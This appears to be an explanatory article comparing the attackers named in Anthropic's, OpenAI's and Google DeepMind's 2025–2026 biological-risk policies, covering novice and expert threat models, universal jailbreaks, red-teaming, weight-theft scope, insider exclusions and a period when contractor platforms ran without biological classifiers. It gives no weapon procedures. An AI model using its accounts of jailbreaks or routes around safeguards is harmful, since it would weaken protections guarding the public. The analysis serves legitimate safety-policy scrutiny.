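# The attackers named in the 2025 biological-risk precautions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

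## The three companies' decisions and the attackers they named

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released an AI model with extra safeguards against its use in making biological weapons. The companies develop the large language models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, respectively. Each added the safeguards because it could not rule out that its new model could help someone build such a weapon, though none had shown that its model could do so. Each also published a description of the people it wanted to stop.

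Each company made its decision under its frontier safety policy, a written protocol for keeping the risks of its most advanced models at a level it considers acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published examples. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

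All three policies group biology with other threats. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while OpenAI pairs biological with chemical threats. Biology still gets most of the attention. Anthropic's filters for its May release at first covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for the whole category because, it says, biological threats could do more damage.

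### The releases of May to August 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which are stricter than the ASL-2 standards that had covered all its earlier models. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the ASL-3 standards. The company left open the possibility of removing or adjusting the new protections if later testing showed that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

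In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the level that OpenAI calls High capability, according to Fortune (2025). On 17 July the company launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI product to get that label for biological risk, according to *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (Nolan, 2025). But OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High.

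Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several hypotheses in parallel. The company watches for what it calls critical capability levels, and its tests include an alert threshold to warn when a model may be approaching one. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

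OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. Only the reasoning model received the biological safeguards discussed here. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July position almost word for word. It treats the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High and again reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

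All four releases were therefore precautionary designations, in which the company applied a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model had reached that threshold. This is easy to miss in Nolan's article, which explains the High label as meaning that ChatGPT Agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and only afterwards quotes Boaz Barak, of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company could not be sure of that. Barak added that releasing the model without the safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible, a view the companies shared despite their uncertainty.

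### Why a threshold has to name a person

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company defines before any of its models reach it. The company tests new models against that level, and if one reaches it, stronger safeguards must be in place before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the threshold as a trigger for moving from one safety standard to the next.

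Tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise, so a policy also needs a rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it. OpenAI relies more on judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders weighs the test results with any other evidence, then makes a recommendation to the leadership. Google DeepMind allows for doubt with an alert threshold that triggers early.

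In principle, a company could set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm instead of on a model's abilities. Such a limit would measure what people care about, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, judges it hard to apply reliably because nobody can estimate the numbers well (*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, 2025). Ability is easier to test, but a statement about ability needs more detail before it means anything.

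Whether a model helps people make biological weapons depends on who is asking. Suppose it gives three people the same clear explanation of why a laboratory procedure failed. An experienced virologist would already have known the reason. A historian could not use the explanation without a laboratory or experience working in one. A chemistry graduate with a laboratory bench and a free summer might make some progress with it.

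So a threshold has to specify whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and which other tools they would have had without it. The increase in someone's ability to cause harm from using the model, measured against a stated baseline, is usually called uplift. If a person could complete three stages of a ten-stage project with a search engine and five with the model, the uplift is two stages. The same model might add nothing for someone who could complete eight stages unaided.

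The baseline matters because a company that compared each new model with last month's models would find a small increase every time and might never see a threshold crossed, even as the increases added up. All three companies avoid this by comparing with a world that has weaker AI or none: Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with an attacker who uses no generative AI. Anthropic admits in its policy that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Participants in a 2025 test could not easily be returned to the conditions of 2023.

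The threshold depends on the attacker, even when the weapon stays the same. Anthropic's next level up, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programmes that already employ expert teams. A model could help a beginner a great deal and such a programme hardly at all, and a policy defined only in terms of "help" could not distinguish the two cases.

Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear and radiological ones, so security depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skill. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies have converged on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", which a model crosses when its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would need.

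### Four people who are easy to confuse

Company documents use the security term "threat actor" for any kind of attacker. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applies it to two groups that may have nothing in common. The part on misuse uses it for people who want a chatbot's help with a weapon, while the part on security uses it for hacktivists, criminal hackers, corporate spies and others who might break into Anthropic's computers. Both groups are distinct from the people companies hire to play the attacker.

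For comparison, a shop owner keeps behind the counter every firework that a twelve-year-old could set off without help. The rule refers to a twelve-year-old, but the clerk mostly has to deal with somebody else, perhaps a sixteen-year-old boy with a borrowed identity card. A stricter clerk will not keep out a burglar who climbs through the storeroom window at night. To check on the clerk, the owner pays a nineteen-year-old drama student who looks young for her age to try to buy rockets without showing a card. The owner learns from her visit whether the clerk asks for a card, but not whether a twelve-year-old could light the rockets.

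**The person in the threshold** corresponds to the twelve-year-old. Companies use this person to decide how dangerous the model would be if it answered freely, so the description covers what the attacker has studied and what money, time and equipment he has. It need not cover his skill at tricking a chatbot.

**The attacker whom the deployment safeguards must stop** is a user who tries to get harmful answers out of a released model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate automated systems that check what the user writes or what the model produces and can block the dangerous part. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer despite these defences. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak can be reused to get answers to most of the harmful questions in a whole domain.

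This user may have much more skill than the person in the threshold, or may rely on someone else's. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives most weight to the possibility that an effective universal jailbreak becomes public and would-be attackers use it. The company also considers attackers who devise their own, get one privately, or exploit the looser access it grants to vetted customers. The user may also be a trained biologist. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary by a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, notes that OpenAI planned for both beginners and experts who want to work more easily.

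**The thief the security measures must stop** wants the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model on other computers, where the developer's classifiers and monitoring no longer apply. The thief needs to know about networks, passwords and perhaps employees' habits, but he doesn't need to know biology because he could pass the weights to someone who does. Anthropic therefore keeps its security standard separate from its deployment standard, and a company can be strong on one and weak on the other. Google DeepMind has since raised its security requirements to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revised policy.

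**The tester** plays the attacker so that the company can find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers use different versions of the model for two jobs. To learn what a model is capable of, they often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. A low score from a model that keeps refusing would be poor evidence of what it knows, and a determined attacker might get past the refusals anyway. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, to approximate the most that an attacker could extract. To learn whether the safeguards hold, testers keep them switched on and try to break them.

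Testers often know far more than the attackers they stand in for. OpenAI asked sixteen experienced red-teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, to look for ways around ChatGPT Agent's defences. Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts examine what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. Experts are well suited to testing safeguards, since most beginners will probably miss any weakness that experts cannot find. They are less reliable for judging what a beginner could do with the model's answers, because they have to imagine lacking their own knowledge. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by also hiring contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology to act as novices.

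The labels below belong to the person in each company's threshold. "STEM" stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Company | Threshold | Short label for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds |
| OpenAI | High capability, biological and chemical | Novice |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Low-resourced actor |

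## Anthropic: people with basic science training, and thieves short of a state

Anthropic describes the attacker in its CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches that threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" who want to obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. In the report it published with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background.

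Millions of people have a science or engineering degree. Under Anthropic's description, a degree in mechanical engineering or computer science counts as much as one in microbiology, though only the microbiologist is likely to have grown microbes in a laboratory. The description specifies the attacker's education but not his money, his equipment or the size of any group he belongs to.

The threshold covers help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, so a model could cross it by helping with a single stage. But the report's explanation describes people who want to "create/obtain and deploy" one, which means both getting a weapon and using it. Anthropic designed its safeguards around the whole process, and said in its launch announcement that it wanted to stop the model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end" work on such weapons. It was not trying to hide single facts that anyone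 can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

### Acting before the verdict

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold that ordinary protections were sufficient. But that model had improved on some tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and the company expected later models to approach the threshold soon. So it decided to put the stricter protections on its next top model even if testing had not shown a need for them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and wanted to start early on the refinements it expected they would need.

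The results for Claude Opus 4 gave grounds for the doubt. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under the less strict ASL-2 protections.

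There is a good case for acting in this order. As Anthropic pointed out, the closer a model comes to the threshold, the longer it takes to settle the model's status. A company that waits for the result must either hold the model back until testing ends or release it with weaker protections while its status is most uncertain. Unneeded safeguards have drawbacks too, mainly that they use extra computing and occasionally block a biology student's innocent question. But Anthropic can switch them off later, whereas it can't take back help already given to a weapon-maker.

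Anthropic did not publish which weapons its threat models covered or how it thought a graduate might get them, because it feared that these details would make attempts more likely. The fear is reasonable, since a list of routes that experts think a graduate could manage would help a graduate who wanted to try. But without the details, outsiders can't check the judgements based on them. They do know that Anthropic consulted mainly the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, along with a wider group of experts at a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised, and that it was still unsure how long an attacker would need access to the model and how many potential attackers there are.

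### From a hard project to dozens of questions

Anthropic's argument starts with the work an attacker must do. The experts it consulted described processes that require extensive knowledge and practical skill, often fail, and frequently include at least one bottleneck, a step where most attempts would get stuck. The routes that worried Anthropic most take weeks or months.

A non-expert taking such a route would run into repeated problems, and Anthropic expects that he would need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks or months. The released model refuses such queries, so he would also need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore put most of its effort into making these jailbreaks rare and short-lived. If it succeeds, a clever user may still extract an occasional answer, but the non-expert won't get the sustained help he needs for a long project.

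Help throughout a project could matter much more than a single good answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has ten stages and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting through each one. His chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Advice that raises his chance at one stage to 90% lifts his overall chance only to about 12%. The same improvement at every stage lifts it to about 35%.

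Bottlenecks complicate this reasoning. Suppose instead that nine stages each succeed 95% of the time and the remaining one succeeds 10% of the time. The beginner then has about a 6% chance of finishing, and advice that raised the hard stage to 50% would raise that chance to about 32%. A short conversation about the hard stage could then provide most of the increase. Anthropic's emphasis on prolonged help therefore depends on the hard steps needing many rounds of trial and advice. That is plausible for laboratory work, where it is often difficult to find out what went wrong, but the company has not published the evidence.

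Anthropic also acknowledged that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. The company was not confident about how likely this was, and "provisionally" left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice.

### What counts as enough protection

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this vague standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals get and use CBRN weapons, and then to put "significant obstacles" on those paths.

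Anthropic considered and rejected stricter readings of its policy that would have required it to guard every path to misuse, however improbable, or to have safeguards that worked every time. It argued that the policy also required it to monitor its defences and repair them quickly, which would make little sense if it expected them never to fail. It added that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. Making them harder to find and use would close what it considered by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse.

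This is a sensible way to defend against a danger that Anthropic itself called "not yet empirically established". Nobody can define or measure 90% protection against such an attack. Still, Anthropic interpreted its promise in the same document in which it declared the promise kept, and it based its choice of the likeliest paths on threat models that it withheld. The company acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little guidance and those whose approach to CBRN weapons it had not focused on.

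The new classifiers were narrower still, because at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them to some other kinds of weapon. For someone who wanted a chemical weapon, it relied on older defences, such as training the model to refuse. In practice, then, the attacker Anthropic made new efforts to stop in 2025 was a graduate who wanted a biological weapon and needed months of help.

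### The thieves Anthropic planned for

A stolen model would let that graduate ask his questions unmonitored for months. The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights, and it lists the attackers this covers.

| Kind of thief | Does the standard cover them? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
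| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Basic insiders: employees without access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No |
| Sophisticated insiders: employees who have that access or can request it | No |

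Whether a state is in scope for Anthropic depends on how much effort it puts into the attack. A government that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is in scope, but one that recruits an Anthropic employee or develops a new method of attack specifically for Anthropic's systems is not. Anthropic also excludes the ten or so non-state groups that can build new attacks using zero-day flaws, which are weaknesses the software's makers don't yet know about.

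Anthropic's word "sophisticated" is misleading when applied to employees, because it describes their access, not their skill. An engineer who can request a few hours on a system that processes the weights is a sophisticated insider even if he has never stolen anything, while an expert hacker in the accounts department who lacks such access is a basic one.

The controls that Anthropic described in May 2025 would hinder even the insiders its standard excludes, though Anthropic doesn't promise to stop them. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a thief who has to move them slowly is more likely to be noticed.

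### Does the reason for the exclusions fit a thief?

Anthropic says it excludes the strongest outside attackers because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". As a claim about weapon-making, this is easy to accept for some states, because a government with its own weapons scientists does not need a model's help with undergraduate microbiology. Anthropic also concluded, before releasing Claude Opus 4, that the model did not require ASL-4, the company's next set of safeguards.

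The reason works less well for theft, because a state could pass the weights to an armed group it supports or lose them to another thief. Whoever ended up with them might be the kind of person the CBRN-3 threshold describes, and the model would help that person just as much regardless of what the original thief knew.

Anthropic excludes some non-state groups because of their hacking ability, but a group that can find zero-day flaws may have no biologists. Some governments also have good hackers and no biological weapons programme. If Anthropic wants to exclude these attackers because the model would add little to their abilities, it needs evidence about their skill in biology, but its definition of the group mentions only their resources and hacking.

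A better reason may be that no AI company yet knows how to keep such attackers out. In its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans ambitious research projects to reach "unprecedented levels of security" against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it would not need if it already had a working defence. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to promise in 2025 only what it could deliver, but that gives no assurance that a theft by one of these groups would be harmless.

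The two sides of the list have also become harder to separate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes case studies of a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to attack many victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier, and it concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This evidence suggests that a count of "about ten" highly capable groups will go out of date quickly and that the thieves Anthropic promised to stop are getting stronger, though the cases do not show that a lone hacktivist could now steal a frontier model.

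### The insider amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which employees the security standard was meant to guard against. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly capable and working for a government. The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. The main effect of the change was that the standard no longer covered theft by an employee who has access to the weights and acts on his own behalf.

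Anthropic's reason for excluding states would have fit employees poorly, because an engineer at an AI company very probably has a STEM degree and no training in weapons work, and so closely matches the attacker in the threshold. In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic instead argued from numbers. Its CBRN-3 threat models involve "large numbers of users" with access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. Only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not significantly affect the risk.

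The argument is strong as long as the employee keeps the model to himself. Very few people want to cause mass death, and one of them is far less likely to be among a small group of vetted engineers than among the millions who use a chatbot. The argument is weaker if the employee publishes the weights, because one theft could then give many people a model without safeguards, and the small number of possible thieves would matter much less.

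In its *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series of assessments of its models, Anthropic considered the possibility that a thief would strip the safeguards from a stolen model and make it widely available. It judged this unlikely because the theft would be difficult and the thief would have to keep the model in circulation without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. But the first reason depends on security that the company does not claim would stop a sophisticated insider. A theft would also be harder to remedy than a jailbreak, because Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within days of finding a jailbreak but cannot delete copies of the weights from strangers' computers.

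Anthropic also relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it was going to fall short. The changelog explains the change but not its timing. Commenting on later changes to Anthropic's thresholds in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that a company must sometimes loosen its rules on good evidence, but argued that the bar should be much higher than it is, especially when a pending event prompts the change. By that standard, Anthropic's argument from numbers needed more than a short paragraph at the back of a policy. The company did say at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

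Neither version of the footnote covered a problem that arose later. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the attacker in its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and that such a person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

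Contractors on these platforms did not need to steal the weights or use a jailbreak to get past the biological classifiers. The amendment was based on how few employees could steal a model, while tens of thousands of people outside the company were using models with those classifiers switched off. The harm seems to have been slight. Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors wrote, and staff then read the most worrying conversations that did not come from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Most of the conversations were short, which is somewhat reassuring if Anthropic is right that attackers need prolonged help. Even so, the company raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thought it more likely that other gaps of this kind existed.

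### The attacker in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons instead of treating all four kinds of weapon as one problem. Its reason, which Barak had also given, was that materials are the bigger obstacle for nuclear and radiological weapons. It divided chemical and biological weapons into known ones, which it calls non-novel, and new ones that would be worse than anything in the past. The threshold for known weapons, now often labelled CB-1, succeeds CBRN-3.

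The current policy describes attackers with the same education as before: "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", again with undergraduate STEM degrees as the example. It adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. In its February risk report, Anthropic described individuals or small groups with "limited resources", the kind of people who sometimes attempt mass murder for reasons that may never become clear. It worried that a capable model could raise such novices to the level of experts.

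In 2026 Anthropic specified the attacker's budget and motive, which its 2025 wording had not done. It also gave priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic, because one success could be catastrophic. It thought a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to catch him.

In February Anthropic would still say only that its best models "potentially do meet" the threshold and that its uncertainty was high. One reason was that it did not know enough about the skills and other characteristics of real attackers. Experts also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a job and struggle to write down. The company could test its models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

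The precaution may have prolonged the doubt. Anthropic stopped running its expensive trials with human participants on its most capable models, which would get ASL-3 protections anyway, and saved the trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. For Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, it therefore quoted trial results from Claude Opus 4. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it leaves the most capable models without new trial results on the original question.

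Anthropic's language became firmer over the following months. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold. Gentic.news reported that Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met it. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic was acting in August as though its models had crossed the threshold. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also treats that model as having reached the lower threshold.

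Anthropic kept the same description of the attacker as it moved from precaution to something close to a finding. The phrase about undergraduate STEM degrees appears in the summary of the Mythos Preview card and again in the July 2026 policy. One likely reason is that Anthropic had been applying the safeguards for this threshold since May 2025, so it did not need to change the description to avoid new obligations.

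The wording of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, did change. Its attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the help of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team lacks any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon. At first, a model would have reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team. Since 26 May 2026, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for the missing specialist.

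Anthropic said that the revision follows the danger more closely. This claim has some merit, because a team that still has to recruit the specialist has not solved its hardest problem. But a model could also make the project easier in other ways, and Mowshowitz worried about a threshold that covers only one path. The change also had a practical effect in August, when Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new definition, as The Next Web reported. Under the old wording, that statement would have come close to admitting that the models had crossed the threshold.

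Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had also not crossed the higher threshold. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence, found that most of the case for this conclusion depended on the model's failure to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people tested it. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

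Anthropic has changed its description of the thieves as well as the weapon-makers, and its current policy has no long list of thieves. For known weapons, it recommends that every developer take precautions against "opportunistic theft" and show that individuals and fairly small teams would not become much more dangerous by stealing a model. In its February report, Anthropic summed up its own position by saying that most attackers would find the weights hard to steal, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Read literally, that leaves out even the untargeted state attacks that the 2025 standard covered. But it may only be a looser summary, since Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

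For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry defend models against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. It says it can't commit to that standard alone, and plans instead to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses. If one of its models crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons now, the attacker that threshold describes could be much richer than the thieves Anthropic's security was designed to stop.

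The first cases of biological misuse that Anthropic has made public also involved people with more training than the CB-1 attacker needs. They were scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. That headline makes a stronger claim than other coverage, such as a report by WDBO, a Florida radio station, which described unnamed people attempting research that could have led to biological weapons, including one request for help making a virus more harmful. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and warned that they were not typical, so they can't show whether more researchers than graduates attempt misuse. A researcher may already know how to do much of the laboratory work, and so might need far fewer answers than the dozens Anthropic expects a beginner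 to seek.

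## OpenAI: novices first, with experts as a second route to harm

OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model could do for a beginner. But in the summer of 2025, before it launched ChatGPT Agent, it also prepared for experts who might seek the model's help with a biological weapon. The misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 included trained researchers like these.

### High and Critical

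In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Help is counterfactual if the novice could not have got it with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model does not reach High by repeating what a patient novice could have found with a search engine in 2021.

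A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. An attacker's training would hardly matter in the second case, because the model would do the skilled work.

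If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI associates the High threshold with more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by "non-state actors". The framework as a whole concerns harm on a very large scale, so these attackers could hurt a great many people. OpenAI defines that scale as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

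Starting with novices and known threats makes sense if the main danger is a growing number of capable attackers. Some experts already know how to make these weapons, but few of them want to. If anyone with some technical training could get that knowledge from a model, many more people could try. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Heidecke said that AI was not yet creating completely unknown biological threats and that OpenAI worried more about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

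### How much a novice already knows

The word "relevant" leaves room for disagreement about who counts as a novice. Axios explained "novice uplift" as help for people without a background in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted the same day, refers to "people with minimal expertise" in its main text and "novice actors with basic relevant training" in a footnote. An accountant has minimal expertise and a hospital laboratory technician has basic relevant training, but they would need very different amounts of help.

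A model will probably be able to guide the technician through a project well before it can guide the accountant, so a company that has the technician in mind will reach its threshold and start its safeguards sooner. OpenAI's framework gives no example of a qualifying background, whereas Anthropic names an undergraduate STEM degree. In its tests of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had people from STEM fields other than biology play the novices, which suggests that it would count an engineer's background as "relevant".

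OpenAI's High definition is also narrow because it mentions only help to "create" a biological threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company thresholds typically cover help to "obtain, produce, or deploy" one. Read strictly, OpenAI's definition leaves out a novice who obtains a finished weapon and needs help only to use it. OpenAI closed that gap in the ChatGPT Agent system card, where the attacker may acquire a threat instead of creating it and then deploys it.

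### A threshold for novices and a plan for experts

In the June post, OpenAI warned that its models might help beginners recreate biological threats and "assist highly skilled actors in creating bioweapons". A month later, it described these risks as two "pathways" in the ChatGPT Agent card. On the novice pathway, which OpenAI calls its "threshold of record", the model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. On the expert pathway, it helps experts "create, modify, and deploy" known threats. Outside specialists identified the expert pathway while working with OpenAI on its threat model, and the company added safeguards against it before the launch.

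| Who uses the model | Kind of biological threat | How OpenAI covered it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Known | High threshold and novice pathway |
| Expert | Known, including modified versions | Expert pathway, but no threshold |
| Expert | Novel and highly dangerous | Critical threshold |
| Anyone, if the model does all the work | Regulated or novel | Critical threshold |

Experts deserve attention even though there are far fewer of them than novices, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that makes each of them ten times likelier to succeed raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.1. Suppose ten experts want to do the same, each with a 1 in 100 chance. A model that increases each expert's chance by half raises the expected number from 0.1 to 0.15. The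 help to experts therefore adds more than half as many expected attacks as the help to novices. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a company can't safely dismiss either group.

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it must have strong safeguards, and the pathways define what those safeguards have to withstand. An expert's gains do not count towards the High threshold, but the safeguards have to hold against experts as well.

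The definition of High would not require safeguards for a model that helped experts a great deal with known threats but did little for novices. Such a model is plausible, because the specialists who assessed ChatGPT Agent thought people with laboratory experience would benefit from it most. OpenAI's internal advisers could still recommend safeguards for it, but they are not required to. OpenAI could also stop planning for experts without changing its framework, which does not mention the expert pathway.

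In the summer of 2025, the gap made little practical difference. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High, so the safeguards were running for everyone, and it had prepared for a more skilled attacker than its threshold required. In June, OpenAI also described its red-teamers as working "just like a determined and well-resourced adversary might", which implies a much stronger attacker than a novice.

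### From attacker profiles to critical steps

OpenAI used imagined attackers to work out which kinds of help its models should not give. With outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, it wrote scenarios that varied the attacker's motives, resources and abilities, along with the biological agent, the route to a weapon and the likely harm. It concentrated on plausible, harmful scenarios in which AI played a central part and which offered lessons for other cases.

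OpenAI then drew up a "weaponization lifecycle", a sequence of phases through which an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It listed possible techniques for each phase, dozens in all, and looked for the points at which the attacker would want a model's help, for example as a source of knowledge or as an agent that carries out tasks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concluded that he would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

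OpenAI calls a step in this sequence critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, it is "commonly observed across multiple threat actor types", and AI plays a central part in completing it. OpenAI calls a step semi-critical if it is common and AI makes it easier, but some attackers can do without the step.

OpenAI lists nation states, terrorist organisations and lone wolves as types of attacker. It includes states even though the High threshold is about terrorism by people who do not work for one. Including them does not commit OpenAI to stopping a government, but it helps the company find the steps that matter, because a novice is unlikely to avoid a step that even a state has to take. If the model refuses to help with that step, the novice has few ways around it.

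Because the condition requires a step to be common to different types of attacker, OpenAI's definition could also leave out a problem that only poorly equipped beginners face, even though its threshold is about beginners. The semi-critical category would not catch that problem, because its steps have to be common too. Such an omission is less likely if two types of attacker are enough, because lone wolves and terrorist groups probably share many problems that states don't have.

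OpenAI has not published the attacker profiles or the list of steps, which could help an attacker. It said its conclusions are sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and promised to revisit them if, for instance, relations between states became more hostile or the market for commercial laboratory services changed. In the June post, OpenAI conceded that its tests also rely on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon. It went ahead anyway because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

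### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI used this work to sort biological content into categories and describes three of them as the most important. Two of the three concern dual-use biology, knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons.

| Category | What it contains | What the public gets | What vetted customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
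| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully assist someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine | No detailed, practical help | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | General answers | General answers |

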